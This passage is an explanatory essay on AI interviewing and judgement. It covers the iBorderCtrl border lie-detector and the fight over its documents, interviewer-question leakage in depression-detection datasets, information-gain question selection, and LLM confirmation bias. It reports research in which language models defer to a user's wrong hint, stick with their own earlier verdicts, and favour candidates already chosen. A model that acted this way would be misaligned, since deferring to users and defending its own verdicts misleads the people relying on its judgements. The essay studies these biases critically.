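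Accuracy varied widely around these averages, from 38% to 100% for truthful individuals and from 10% to 100% for deceptive ones. The 38% score was for the only truthful woman in the nine tests. The whole truthful group contained just three women, so the experiment provided very little evidence about truthful women in general. Ten of the 32 participants were Asian or Arabic and the rest were white Europeans. O'Shea and colleagues warned that these imbalances might affect the results and called for more data.

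Even if the accuracy carried over to real borders, most of the people flagged would be honest. Suppose that 10,000 people cross, 1% of them are lying, and the two averages are the chances of classifying a lying or an honest traveller as a whole correctly. The system would flag about 74 of the 100 liars and about 2,420 of the 9,900 honest travellers, so only about 3% of those flagged would be lying. A guard who treated the flag as strong evidence would usually be wrong, but one who used it only to choose whom to ask one more question would do less harm.

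### The criticism and the developers' answer

A reporter for The Intercept tried the system before crossing from Serbia into Hungary and answered every question honestly. The system marked four of her 16 answers as false and gave her a score of 48. The Hungarian officer said this meant she should undergo further checks, but nobody carried them out. One traveller's result cannot establish an error rate, but one wrong judgement in four is roughly in line with the results of the test on role-players. The reporter saw her result only after filing a request under European privacy law.

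Ray Bull, a professor of criminal investigation, told The Intercept that there was no evidence that tiny facial movements accurately indicate lying. The psychologist Ewout Meijer argued in MIT Technology Review's *Lie detectors have always been suspect. AI has made the problem worse* (2020) that software might read facial movements better than people do and still be unable to infer deception from them. Janet Rothwell, who trained the first version of the underlying software, Silent Talker, said it never exceeded 80% accuracy while she worked on it and failed when people wore glasses. *The politics of deceptive borders* (Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik, 2019) places the project in the longer history of attempts to detect deception.

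The company behind Silent Talker replied that such criticism was "not relevant" to its software and "the statistics used are not appropriate". The software learns combinations of movements from examples rather than looking for a fixed set of expressions, and James O'Shea told MIT Technology Review that it needs no working model of deception. This design avoids the objection to treating particular expressions as signs of lying, but Meijer's objection still applies. If no combination of movements reliably accompanies lying across different people and situations, a network will learn whatever happened to separate the liars from the truth-tellers in its training data. The company also said it had run further experiments, with hundreds of participants in total, but some were confidential.

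The developers' other defence was that the system would only advise. Khan, Crockett and colleagues (2021), in *Deception in the eyes of deceiver*, explain that iBorderCtrl combined the results of several tools, gave little weight to immature ones and left out results based on poor data. They wanted any use of such a system to involve a human. They also acknowledge that psychological research generally finds no useful clues to lying in non-verbal behaviour, and that people judge deception better from what they hear than from what they see. Giving a tool little weight limits the damage a bad score can do, but it also limits how much the tool can improve the decision, which was its purpose.

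The project argued on its website that problems of discrimination and human dignity could not arise because the test was voluntary. But consent does not make a score more accurate, and a traveller who volunteers can still receive a worse score than someone who answered just as honestly.

The official accounts also differ on what took place at the borders. MIT Technology Review reports that the project screened volunteers there, and the project's report on CORDIS describes extensive pilot tests in three countries. In *Parliamentary question*, the European Commission's written answer to the European Parliament, Johansson (2020) stated that, according to the project, the trials had involved only project staff. Johansson added that nobody had planned to pilot or deploy a working system.

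### The fight over the documents

Patrick Breyer, a German member of the European Parliament, asked the European Research Executive Agency, which managed the funding, for the project's documents. In January 2019 the agency partly released some of them and withheld the rest, and Breyer sued. The EU's General Court partly annulled the agency's decision in December 2021, according to *Breyer Case*, a summary by the law firm DeBandt. The court found that the agency had not fully examined the request for documents on the project's authorisation and had released too little about how the project was carried out.

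The General Court nevertheless let the agency protect the commercial interests of the companies and universities involved. According to Patrick Breyer's *iBorderCtrl*, an account on his website, the public could see general discussions of the reliability, ethics and legality of such technology, but not the parts about iBorderCtrl's own tools, including the safeguards against false positives. Breyer also reports that the Commission, in reply to his parliamentary questions, admitted that the project had never evaluated its error rate or compared it between groups. If so, full disclosure would not have shown how accurate the system was at the border.

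Breyer appealed to the EU's Court of Justice, arguing that the public interest outweighed the commercial one, and lost in September 2023. The Court did correct the General Court for relying on the project participants' legal duty to respect fundamental rights. It held that such a duty does not prove that the participants complied, so it cannot justify withholding documents that people need in order to check whether they did. The error did not change the outcome because the Court found that the General Court's judgment did not depend on it.

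The secrecy matters more because one system both asked the questions and scored the answers. In *Murchison*, the defence could not test the impression a judge had formed of a witness in a secret session. A traveller who never sees the score is in a similar position, and an outside expert who cannot see how the system works is not much better off.

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, classes polygraphs and similar AI tools as high-risk, rather than banning them, when public authorities use them in migration, asylum, border control or law enforcement. High-risk systems must meet requirements on data quality, accuracy and human oversight, among other things. Other EU or national law may still forbid a lie detector that the Act classes as high-risk. The Act's ban on most AI that infers people's emotions covers workplaces and education, not border checks. High-risk systems for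 borders are listed in a part of the EU's register that the public cannot see.

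## Depression interviews in which the questions gave away the answer

An interviewer's questions can reveal what the interviewer suspects, as can the attitude planned for iBorderCtrl's avatar. Researchers have measured how much the questions reveal by training software to detect depression from the interviewer's words alone.

The interviews came from DAIC-WOZ, a collection of 189 English-language interviews with US adults. Gratch, Artstein and colleagues (2014) introduced it in *The Distress Analysis Interview Corpus of human and computer interviews*. The interviewer is Ellie, an animated character on a screen. WOZ stands for "Wizard of Oz", because hidden people controlled Ellie from another room. DeVault, Artstein and colleagues (2014) explain in *SimSensei Kiosk* that one operator chose Ellie's words and another chose nods and other gestures, because a single person found it hard to do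 both.

The first operator had 191 prepared utterances, including 87 interview questions and 26 requests to continue, such as "could you tell me more about that?" Most of the rest were brief reactions like "uh huh" or "i'm sorry". DeVault and colleagues saw the consistency of these prepared utterances as an advantage over human interviewers, but the operator still decided which questions to ask and when to follow up.

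Before the interview, each participant filled in the PHQ-8, a questionnaire about eight symptoms of depression over the previous two weeks. They rated each symptom from 0 to 3, and researchers usually classify anyone with a total of 10 or more as depressed, although the PHQ-8 is a screening tool and not a diagnosis. Ellie's questions came after the score and could not affect it, so if the questions predict the score, they must contain some information about the participant.

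### Predicting depression from Ellie's words

Several earlier programs had used both sides of the conversation and often scored higher than programs that used only the participant's side. Their developers thought the questions gave useful context for the answers. In *DAIC-WOZ*, Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024) suspected that the programs were using the questions as a shortcut. To check, they trained two kinds of classifier, which is software that learns from labelled examples to sort new ones into groups. One was Longformer, a language model that can process long documents, and the other was a graph convolutional network (GCN), which learns how strongly each word is associated with depression. They trained one version of each on the participants' words and another on Ellie's.

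They compared the versions by F1, a score that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. For the depressed group it is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of depressed participants the classifier flags, FP is the number of other participants it flags, and FN is the number of depressed participants it misses. A perfect classifier scores 1. Burdisso and colleagues calculated F1 for each group and averaged the two.

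The evaluation set had 35 interviews, 12 of them with depressed participants. The scores of the GCN trained on Ellie's words are consistent with it identifying 11 of those 12 and wrongly labelling three of the other 23 participants as depressed. Those counts give an F1 of 22/26, or 0.85, for the depressed group and 0.91 for the other group, with an average of 0.88.

The GCN trained on the participants' words scored 0.85 on average. Longformer scored 0.84 with Ellie's words and 0.72 with the participants'. These differences seem smaller when counted in interviews. The GCN scores are consistent with four errors using Ellie's words and five using the participants', so the difference could be due to a single person. The Longformer scores are consistent with five errors using Ellie's words and nine using the participants'.

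Ellie's words were surprisingly informative, given that she used only 232 different words in the training interviews, while the participants used 5,858. Her later words were also more useful. Longformer scored 0.84 when Burdisso and colleagues gave it only Ellie's words from the second half of each interview, but 0.60 with those from the first half. With the participants' words, the halves differed much less, at 0.73 and 0.67.

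### How a follow-up reveals an answer

In the second half, Ellie asked about past mental health problems. In one interview, Ellie asked whether the participant had ever been diagnosed with depression, and then how long ago. The participant had been about ten and missing a lot of school. Ellie asked "do you still go to therapy now" and, when the participant said they had stopped as a teenager, asked why.

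The GCN trained on Ellie's words based its decision on four questions in this part of the interview, and the question about a diagnosis was not one of them. Burdisso and colleagues explain that Ellie might ask anyone about a diagnosis but asked the more specific questions only after a yes. Because these follow-ups depended on the answer, their presence could separate the two groups in a way that a question asked of everyone could not.

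*When Consistency Becomes Bias* (Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from a later collection. Ellie asked a depressed participant and a non-depressed one whether they still went to therapy. The depressed participant said yes, and Ellie asked whether therapy was useful. The other said "absolutely not", and Ellie asked "why did you stop". A reader could work out both answers from Ellie's questions alone.

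These answers are about treatment, though, and the PHQ-8 measures symptoms over the past two weeks. A person may score low because therapy is working, or high despite never having sought help. A screening tool that relied on questions about therapy would probably do worst with people who have never had any, the people it is most important to find.

### Two more collections and a contrary result

Watawana and colleagues repeated the comparison on DAIC-WOZ and two other collections, E-DAIC and ANDROIDS. E-DAIC extends DAIC-WOZ to 275 interviews. According to *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (Lin, 2026), a fully automatic Ellie replaced the hidden operators in 86 of them. ANDROIDS contains interviews with 116 Italian speakers. Clinicians had diagnosed 64 of them with depression, and the other 52 were similar in age, gender and education. The ANDROIDS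 interviewers were people who had been told to say as little as possible.

The table shows average F1. Watawana and colleagues used the development interviews to choose the best version of each classifier, so the scores on those interviews are likely to be too high. They kept the test interviews separate. For ANDROIDS they trained on four fifths of the interviews, scored the remaining fifth, and repeated this until they had scored every interview.

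| Interviews | Classifier | Participant's words only | Interviewer's words only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANDROIDS | Longformer | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| ANDROIDS | GCN | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| DAIC-WOZ, development | Longformer | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| DAIC-WOZ, development | GCN | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| DAIC-WOZ, test | Longformer | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| DAIC-WOZ, test | GCN | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| E-DAIC, development | Longformer | 0.67 | 0.65 |
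| E-DAIC, development | GCN | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| E-DAIC, test | Longformer | 0.40 | 0.56 |

The interviewers' words gave away the diagnosis most clearly in ANDROIDS. Longformer misjudged roughly two or three of the 116 people when it had the interviewer's words, and about two dozen when it had the participants' words. Chance cannot plausibly explain this gap. The GCN relied on ordinary questions about family, work and the past week, so the interviewers probably spoke differently to patients and non-patients. They may have known who the patients were or reacted to what people told them, but we can't tell which from the scores.

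On the DAIC-WOZ test interviews, however, Longformer did better with the participants' words than with Ellie's. Of the 47 interviews, 14 were with depressed participants, according to *New AI-Driven Tools for Enhancing Campus Well-being* (2026). Longformer's scores are consistent with 12 errors using the participants' words and 16 using Ellie's. A classifier that labelled nobody depressed would have made only 14 errors, so what Longformer learned from Ellie's questions did not help it classify new people. Watawana and colleagues suggest that context-aware models may depend less on such shortcuts. But on E-DAIC's test interviews, the same kind of model did better with Ellie's words.

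Small samples could account for much of this inconsistency. In *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks*, Ishikawa and Duke (2026) compared 96 versions of a depression classifier on E-DAIC's 56 test interviews. When they repeatedly resampled those interviews, the version that had originally ranked first did so in only 32% of the resamples. The DAIC-WOZ and E-DAIC results therefore show that an interviewer's words can reveal something about a participant, but not that they are generally more informative than the participant's own words.

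The transcripts are another source of doubt. ANDROIDS comes without transcripts, and E-DAIC supplies only the participant's side, so Watawana and colleagues used speech recognition for both speakers. They treated the audio between a participant's turns as the interviewer's. In one E-DAIC transcript, Ellie tells a depressed participant "Thanks for watching!", presumably because of a software error. If the software tends to invent phrases during silences, a classifier could be detecting the participant's pauses through words attributed to the interviewer. Watawana and colleagues acknowledge that errors in transcribing speech and identifying speakers could affect the comparison.

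### Judges that have not learned the shortcut

All these classifiers learned from interviews labelled as depressed or not depressed, so they could learn which questions went with which label. An LLM that judges job applicants or patients often has no such training. Ishikawa and Duke argue that an LLM used without it avoids the shortcut, because it has never learned which of Ellie's questions tend to go with depression.

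Lin gave 11 LLMs only the interviewer's side of the DAIC-WOZ interviews and had them rate each participant for depression. The measure was AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen depressed participant gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen participant who is not depressed. Guessing gives 0.5. The median model scored 0.59, just below the 0.60 Lin had predicted. So the questions revealed a little even to models that had not trained on these interviews, but far less than the best trained classifiers suggest. Lin used fairly small models and did not let them reason before answering, and a stronger model could probably infer more from a follow-up question.

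Lin also compared otherwise identical judges, some of which received the whole conversation and others only the participant's words. Adding Ellie's side changed a median of 11% of the decisions about who was above the cut-off. Some of these changes may come from leakage and others from the judges understanding the answers better.

Including the interviewer's words can also add noise. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, trained a model to estimate PHQ-8 scores from E-DAIC. When they removed speech that their software attributed to the interviewer, the text version's average error fell from 3.76 to 3.36 points on the 24-point scale. The test was limited because they removed only 8% of the turns in a typical interview and had not checked how accurately the software identified the speakers. But it is evidence that a model does not always benefit from the interviewer's words, even as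 a shortcut.

### When a follow-up is evidence

Ellie's questions can contain real evidence, although Burdisso and colleagues call the use of them a bias. If Ellie asks someone how long ago they were diagnosed, they have probably just reported a diagnosis. A judge whose recording is missing that answer can reasonably infer the diagnosis from the follow-up question.

Once the judge has the answer, the follow-up may add nothing. Suppose that Ellie chooses the next question using only the answer just given. Then

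P(depressed | answer, follow-up) = P(depressed | answer)

Once the judge has the person's answer, learning which follow-up Ellie asked should not change the judge's estimate. A judge that treats the answer and the follow-up as separate signs of depression counts the same evidence twice.

Suppose 30% of participants are depressed, about the share in DAIC-WOZ, and depressed people are four times as likely as others to report a past diagnosis. A participant who reports one then has a 63% chance of being depressed. If the judge counts Ellie's follow-up as a second sign of equal strength, the estimate rises to 87%, although the participant has given only one relevant answer.

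A follow-up question can give the judge extra evidence if the questioner noticed something the transcript leaves out. DeVault and colleagues found that the hidden operators seemed to rely on subtle implications of what people said when deciding when to ask for more. An operator might also have reacted to a shaky voice. The judge could then be right to give the question some weight, but it would be relying on the operator's opinion with no record of the reasons for it, much like the judge in *Murchison* who relied on a witness's manner.

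Burdisso and colleagues combined the two sides by flagging a participant only when the classifier for Ellie's words and the classifier for the participant's words both did. Compared with using Ellie's words alone, the scores are consistent with one fewer error for the GCN and one more for Longformer. These results don't settle whether the questions add information beyond the answers. A better test would compare people who gave the same answer but received different follow-ups. If the follow-up still predicted depression, the questioner must have used some other information.

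A follow-up question can also come from a mistake. The automatic Ellie used speech recognition and rated the emotional tone of individual words with a dictionary. If it misheard a no as a yes, it could ask about a diagnosis that the participant had never received. A judge that took the question as evidence would repeat the mistake, even though the correct answer was in the recording. The automatic Ellie also asked participants to say more based on how long they had spoken, which a judge could mistake for concern about what they had said.

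### What a separate judge still takes from the questioner

A second model that judges the full transcript in a fresh context can still be influenced by the interviewer's tentative judgment, because the follow-up questions can reveal it. Agreement between the two models is then weaker evidence than agreement between two independent judgments, since the second model may have partly copied the first.

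Removing the questions would not undo their effect on the answers, as Snyder and Swann's experiment showed. Ishikawa and Duke had an LLM pick out passages in which each E-DAIC participant talked a lot about symptoms of depression, and others in which the same person hardly mentioned them. A text classifier gave the passages with more talk of symptoms a probability of depression that was 0.42 higher on average.

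Ishikawa and Duke point out that talking about symptoms is a legitimate sign of depression in a clinical interview. However, the questioner partly determines how much of the interview is about symptoms. A questioner that suspects depression and keeps returning to sleep and mood may elicit answers that score higher than the same person's answers would in a more general conversation.

A judge that sees the questions can at least allow for how the interviewer chose them, provided it knows the rule the interviewer followed. If Ellie asks about therapy after every reported diagnosis, the question adds no information beyond the diagnosis itself. If Ellie asks only some of the people who report one, the judge needs to know why. Training a classifier on the questions alone may reveal that they give away the answer, and this can also serve as a routine audit. But showing whether the interviewer had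 a good reason for each follow-up requires a record of what prompted it.

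## How a model chooses its next question

A follow-up question is worth asking if the answer is likely to change what the judge should believe. In adaptive probing, the questioner uses the answers so far to choose each of the few remaining questions, without knowing what the reply will be. Statisticians compare possible questions by *expected information gain*, the amount of uncertainty that a question should remove on average. By this measure, a question can be nearly worthless even if its answer usually seems to confirm a suspicion.

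### Two questions about a weak candidate

The calculation starts from *entropy*, a measure of how uncertain a belief is. If a judge thinks a candidate is weak with probability p, the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This is 1 bit at even odds and 0 when the judge is certain. The expected information gain (EIG) of a question is the entropy before asking it, minus the average entropy afterwards:

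EIG = H(before) − Σ P(answer) × H(after that answer)

Suppose the judge starts from even odds that a candidate is weak, and the questioner can ask one of two questions.

| | Question A | Question B |
|---|---|---|
| Weak candidates who give a weak-looking answer | 90% | 60% |
| Strong candidates who give a weak-looking answer | 70% | 10% |
| Overall chance of a weak-looking answer | 80% | 35% |
| Probability of weakness after a weak-looking answer | 56% | 86% |
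| Probability of weakness after a good answer | 25% | 31% |
| Expected information gain | 0.05 bits | 0.21 bits |

Question A seems to confirm the weakness 80% of the time, but most strong candidates answer it poorly too, so a weak-looking answer should barely change the judge's assessment. Question B seems to confirm the weakness only about a third of the time but yields more than four times as much information. If a candidate's answers are independent once we know their ability, the judge needs at least five questions like A to learn as much as from one like B.

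Question A does harm when the judge doesn't know how often strong candidates fail it. A strong candidate who gets four such questions will give 2.8 weak-looking answers on average, and a judge who counts them will see a pattern of weakness. Asking every candidate the same number of questions would remove the problem of unequal probing, but it would not prevent this mistake.

A sound estimate stays the same on average over the possible answers. The answer to question A raises the probability of weakness by about 6 points in 80% of cases and lowers it by 25 points in the other 20%, so the changes cancel out. An auditor can therefore check whether a system's estimates of weakness rise during interviews, on average over many candidates. If they do, either its first estimates were too low or it is misreading the answers.

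A question can also be uninformative because its answer is close to random. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *BED-LLM* with the game 20 Questions, in which a player tries to identify a famous person. The player cannot predict whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal, and knowing who the person is would barely help. In their example, this question yields 0.01 bits of information, while asking whether the person is European yields 0.80.

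### Models that play guessing games

An LLM interviewer normally writes a plausible next question without calculating how informative the answer is likely to be. Choudhury and colleagues built a system that has an LLM list possible solutions, discards those that conflict with the replies so far, has the LLM propose several questions, and asks the one with the highest expected information gain. On 20 Questions, this raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over simply prompting the LLM for a question.

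Choudhury and colleagues also found that LLMs often suggested solutions that earlier replies had ruled out, and became confident too early. Both problems got worse as the conversation went on. Their example was GPT-4o, an older model, so current models may do this less. An AI interviewer with these problems would choose later questions to fit a belief that the candidate's answers had already contradicted.

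Training can improve a model's choice of questions. In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, Li, Chang and Garcia (2026) trained a small LLM to imitate a program that always asks the question with the highest expected information gain. Its success rate in a puzzle about hidden logic circuits rose from 0 to 93%. Training it to imitate a program that asked random questions was consistently less effective. But the skill did not transfer to a type of puzzle missing from the training, so a model that had learned to question programmers well might still be bad at questioning nurses.

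Another task was to recommend a film after asking about a user's tastes. Models that had learned only which questions to ask gathered useful information but failed to turn it into good recommendations. They did much better after also learning to write down the program's running estimate of the user's tastes. A single model can therefore ask good questions and still judge poorly from the answers.

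### Looking for a yes

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule, and asked them to work out the rule by proposing other triples. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Only six people named it correctly on their first try. Those six had mostly proposed triples that would break the rule they had in mind, while the others had mostly proposed triples that fitted theirs.

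In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a similar task to eleven LLMs, counting three Qwen3 models twice because they ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Each model played 80 games. In each game, the model was given one triple and then had up to 45 turns. On each turn it stated its guess at the hidden rule, proposed a new triple and was told whether that triple fitted the rule. The starting triple always fitted at least four rules, so the model could not identify the hidden rule from that triple alone.

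All eleven models proposed more confirming tests, which fitted their current guess, than disconfirming tests, which violated it. The ratio of disconfirming to confirming tests ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, and success rates ranged from 6% to 73%. Models with higher ratios tended to find the rule more often. But the ratio doesn't fully explain success, because when the Qwen3 models reasoned before replying, their ratios fell and their success rates rose.

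Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two instructions that psychologists had developed for people. The first was to take a property of the model's last triple and construct a new triple with the opposite property. The second was to keep track of two rules, the hidden one and its complement, under neutral names. Among the six models that reasoned first, average success rose from 42% to 56% across the two instructions. Among the five without reasoning, it rose from 19% to 25% with the first instruction but fell to 13% with the second. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

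Confirming tests are sometimes the right ones, as the psychologists Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued in 1987. Suppose a model guesses that the numbers must rise by two, and the only alternative is that they must increase. Testing 8, 10, 12 yields no information because it fits both rules, but testing 1, 2, 10 shows which rule is correct because it fits only the alternative. If the alternative is instead that the numbers must be even and rise by two, testing 3, 5, 7 shows which rule is correct. This is a confirming test because the triple fits the model's guess. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but they kept Wason's ratio because their hidden rules are generally broad, as his was.

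### Starting from someone else's suspicion

A recruiter might tell an AI interviewer that a candidate seems weak in some area and ask it to check. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested a similar situation, with documents in place of a candidate. They asked ten LLMs questions about fictional people and events, and gave them a small collection of documents with a limit of eight searches or document openings. In some trials, the user also named a wrong answer, said they were unsure and asked the model to check.

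The table shows how many percentage points worse the models did after this hint. "Found" means at least one document supporting the correct answer appeared in the search results, and "opened" means the model opened one.

| Model | Loss of accuracy | Drop in "found" | Drop in "opened" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 |
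| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Xiao and Yu detected no loss in Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5, and left out Fable 5 because too many of its responses were missing. The two GPT models mostly made evidence errors, because their searches found less of the contrary evidence. Luna may have found less partly because it put the suggested name into its queries and the search tool matched words. Haiku, GLM and MiniMax mostly made judgement errors. They opened the contrary evidence about as often as before, or slightly less often, but answered wrongly more often.

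These losses may be partly due to the models deferring to the user. When the models had to state their own hypothesis before searching, the effects were smaller and less consistent. So the experiment is better evidence about an interviewer that receives a suspicion from a recruiter than about one that forms its own.

Telling a model to look for evidence against its leading hypothesis had mixed results. After a wrong hint, the instruction raised accuracy by 23.0 points for Qwen3-Next and 30.1 for GLM-5. MiniMax opened contrary evidence 7.0 points more often but became 10.5 points less accurate. A developer who gives an interviewer this instruction should therefore test whether its verdicts improve, because counting balanced questions alone would have suggested that MiniMax had improved.

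A line of questioning can also continue simply because it has begun. Xiao and Yu gave each model a record of ten earlier unproductive searches in some trials and an equally long record of irrelevant searches in others. The unproductive record made eight of nine models less likely to change their approach. Qwen3-Next changed its approach in 23.5% of trials after the unproductive record, compared with 87% after the irrelevant one. In a separate comparison, describing the work as the model's own made no detectable difference, so this tendency is distinct from attachment to a stated verdict.

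### When adaptive questions help

Adaptive questions are most useful when a wrong answer has several possible causes. *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (Wang, Zollo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a student who gets a problem involving both division and decimals wrong. A fixed test may continue with more mixed problems, while an adaptive one tests each skill separately and shows that the student can divide but struggles with decimals. The paper's system learned from past students' answers which questions would be informative, and it predicted new answers better than the alternatives tested, in opinion polls as well as student assessment.

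The method assumes that the order of earlier questions and answers doesn't affect how a person answers the next question. This is reasonable for short arithmetic problems but less so for an interview, where a leading question or a hint of suspicion can change later answers.

Adaptive questions can go wrong even when they don't influence the answers. In *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors*, Wang, Wu and Zeevi (2026) used people's existing answers to an international survey about values. Their system treated each person as resembling some of 2,058 profiles, for which an LLM had estimated the likely answers. It then looked up a limited number of the person's real answers and used them to predict five others. One version chose each question based on the answers so far, and another used a fixed set chosen in advance to be informative. The researchers also compared the two versions on simulated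 people who matched the profiles exactly.

The table shows the average log loss, which is lower when the system gave a higher probability to the answer the person actually chose.

| Questions asked | Real people, adaptive | Real people, fixed | Simulated people, adaptive | Simulated people, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.019 | 1.039 | 1.089 | 1.104 |
| 10 | 1.006 | 1.020 | 1.068 | 1.094 |
| 15 | 1.001 | 0.991 | 1.055 | 1.080 |
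| 20 | 0.999 | 0.977 | 1.043 | 1.074 |

With simulated people, adaptive questions did better at every length in the table. With real people, they were ahead after 5 and 10 questions but behind after 15 and 20. Wang, Wu and Zeevi suggest that real people don't quite fit the profiles, so the adaptive version can settle too early on the wrong ones. It then picks questions that refine the mistaken belief, whereas the fixed set keeps covering other ground. This evidence error can occur without a leading question or a hostile interviewer. The differences are small, and the crossover would probably come after a different number of questions in a job interview, but the risk of refining a mistaken belief should grow with the number of follow-ups.

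### Adaptive and fixed questions in real interviews

The comparison by Su and colleagues comes closer to a live interview. It found that adaptive follow-ups were no better than fixed ones for predicting people's choices in dilemmas. This is weaker evidence against adaptive questions than it seems, because the interviews as a whole did not help predict those choices, which left little chance of detecting a benefit from better follow-ups. Across all 46 participants, predictions from the full transcript were right 40.0% of the time, compared with 40.7% for guessing the most common answer and 39.2% for an LLM that knew nothing about the person.

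The interviewer was also instructed to follow up on answers that were unclear, inconsistent, emotional or characteristic of the person, which is a sensible way to learn about someone's character. But a question's expected information gain depends on what the questioner wants to know, and these questions were not aimed at the dilemmas.

The follow-ups did help predict Myers-Briggs type, one of 16 categories in a popular personality questionnaire. Su and colleagues had an LLM make two guesses at each participant's type. One of the two was right for 32.6% of participants when the LLM had only the ten core answers, and for 54.3% when it also had the adaptive follow-ups. Results improved for fourteen people and got worse for four. The study compared adaptive follow-ups with no follow-ups, so the gain may come from the extra material rather than from adapting the questions. Predictions of the Big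 Five, a more established set of personality traits, hardly changed.

Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in a larger preregistered experiment, described in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*. They interviewed US homeowners about buying windows and doors. An AI interviewer asked 139 of them adaptive questions, and another 154 answered fixed questions with no follow-ups. The adaptive group spoke for nearly twice as long, and its interviews revealed 238 distinct customer needs, compared with 188 from the fixed questions. But an LLM given each person's interview and background data predicted their ratings of advertisements about as accurately for both groups, scoring 0.743 for the adaptive group and 0.742 for the fixed one, where 1 is perfect.

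So adaptive questions can uncover things that fixed ones miss and still not improve a particular judgement. For hiring, the result on customer needs is encouraging if the aim is to find out what a candidate has done. It gives less support to using a long adaptive conversation to predict how they will behave in situations the interview never covered.

Modest candidates may gain the most from being questioned, because they leave out skills that others would mention. *Equitable Evaluation via Elicitation* cites a LinkedIn report that women in the US list 11% fewer skills than men, even with similar jobs and experience. The paper's system can ask about what people leave out. It chooses from a fixed bank of questions written by people, so an auditor can inspect every possible question in advance. It also corrects its scores so that errors have almost no correlation with the Big Five personality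 traits. In a test on simulated people, the measure of that correlation fell from 0.048 to 0.002, and accuracy rose from 93.7% to 100%.

The test was far easier than a real interview. The system asked simulated people two questions to detect a single skill, leadership, which 20% of them had. None of the simulated people tried to deceive it. The reported gains come from correcting the scores, so they do not show that choosing the questions adaptively was better than asking everyone the same two.

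There is also a risk in how the system learns to choose questions. It rewards a question for making the score more certain, using the formula

certainty = 2 × |score − 0.5|

where the score is the estimated probability that the person has the skill. A confident mistake therefore earns as much as a confident correct answer. The system counters this by training the scoring component on the true answers, which are available for simulated people. With real applicants, a developer would need an independent test of the skill. Using the verdicts of earlier interviews instead would teach the system to ask the questions that made those verdicts look certain.

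## What happens when a model can see its own earlier verdict

If an AI interviewer rates a candidate early and can still see that rating later, its tendency to stay consistent could preserve a mistaken rating even after the candidate has given better answers.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, measured this pressure using questions with known answers. They asked a model which of two latitudes was right for a city, such as 16.8 or 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. They then gave it advice, supposedly from another LLM with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, and asked for a final answer. The other LLM did not exist, so the researchers could choose whether the advice agreed, disagreed or offered no opinion. The model could see its first answer in half of the conditions, and in the other half the researchers replaced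 it with "xx". Hiding the answer this way would not work with people, because they would remember what they had said.

Google's Gemma 3 12B, the main model in the experiment, changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. When the advice contradicted the first answer, the model changed 85.0% of hidden answers and 39.2% of visible ones. When the advice agreed with the first answer or contained no opinion, the model never changed a visible answer.

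Changing an answer less often is not necessarily a fault, because these models choose their words partly at random and an unsure model may give a different answer on a second try for no good reason. The model's confidence is better evidence of bias. Kumaran and colleagues calculated it from the probabilities the model assigned to the two options. Seeing its own answer raised the model's confidence in that answer by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the answer contained no new information about the city.

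In another test, Kumaran and colleagues asked the model which of two numbers was even and inserted a wrong first answer. The model replaced it in 74.5% of trials, so it was not simply copying and usually dropped an obvious mistake. Mistakes in rating someone's teamwork are seldom so obvious, and the pressure to keep an earlier verdict probably matters more there.

GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept an answer more often when they could see it. All of these models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

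### Whose verdict it is

When Kumaran and colleagues instead told the model that the earlier answer came from a different LLM, the effect disappeared. The model changed the answer in 33.2% of trials when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, which is not a significant difference.

The experiment suggests that seeing an earlier verdict makes a model less likely to change it only if the verdict is its own. A separate judge should therefore be more likely than the questioner to overrule the questioner's provisional score, even after seeing it.

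But a model can also defer too readily to another model's verdict. Gemma abandoned its hidden answer in 85.0% of trials when the supposed adviser disagreed. A judge that receives the questioner's score as a colleague's opinion might give it too much weight, so withholding the score is safer than relabelling it.

*LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* also suggests that relabelling is not enough. Zhuang, Cao and colleagues described two candidates, each with three good, three bad and three neutral traits, assigned at random. One LLM chose a candidate. The researchers told another LLM about the choice and asked it to interpret the neutral traits. GPT-4o then scored each interpretation from −5 (unfavourable) to +5 (favourable).

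| | Chosen candidate | Rejected candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt says the candidate "was chosen" | 2.30 | −1.6 |
| Prompt says "was chosen by you" | 3.50 | −2.3 |
| 284 people judging their own choices | 2.11 | −2.17 |

Adding "by you" widened the gap, which fits the finding that a model favours its own verdict, but the gap was already 3.9 points without those words. Some of that initial gap may come from the task, since a model asked to comment on a finished decision may defend it. Still, a judge told that a candidate has been rejected may read a harmless trait as a weakness. The experiment included no interview, and the models were of GPT-4o's generation.

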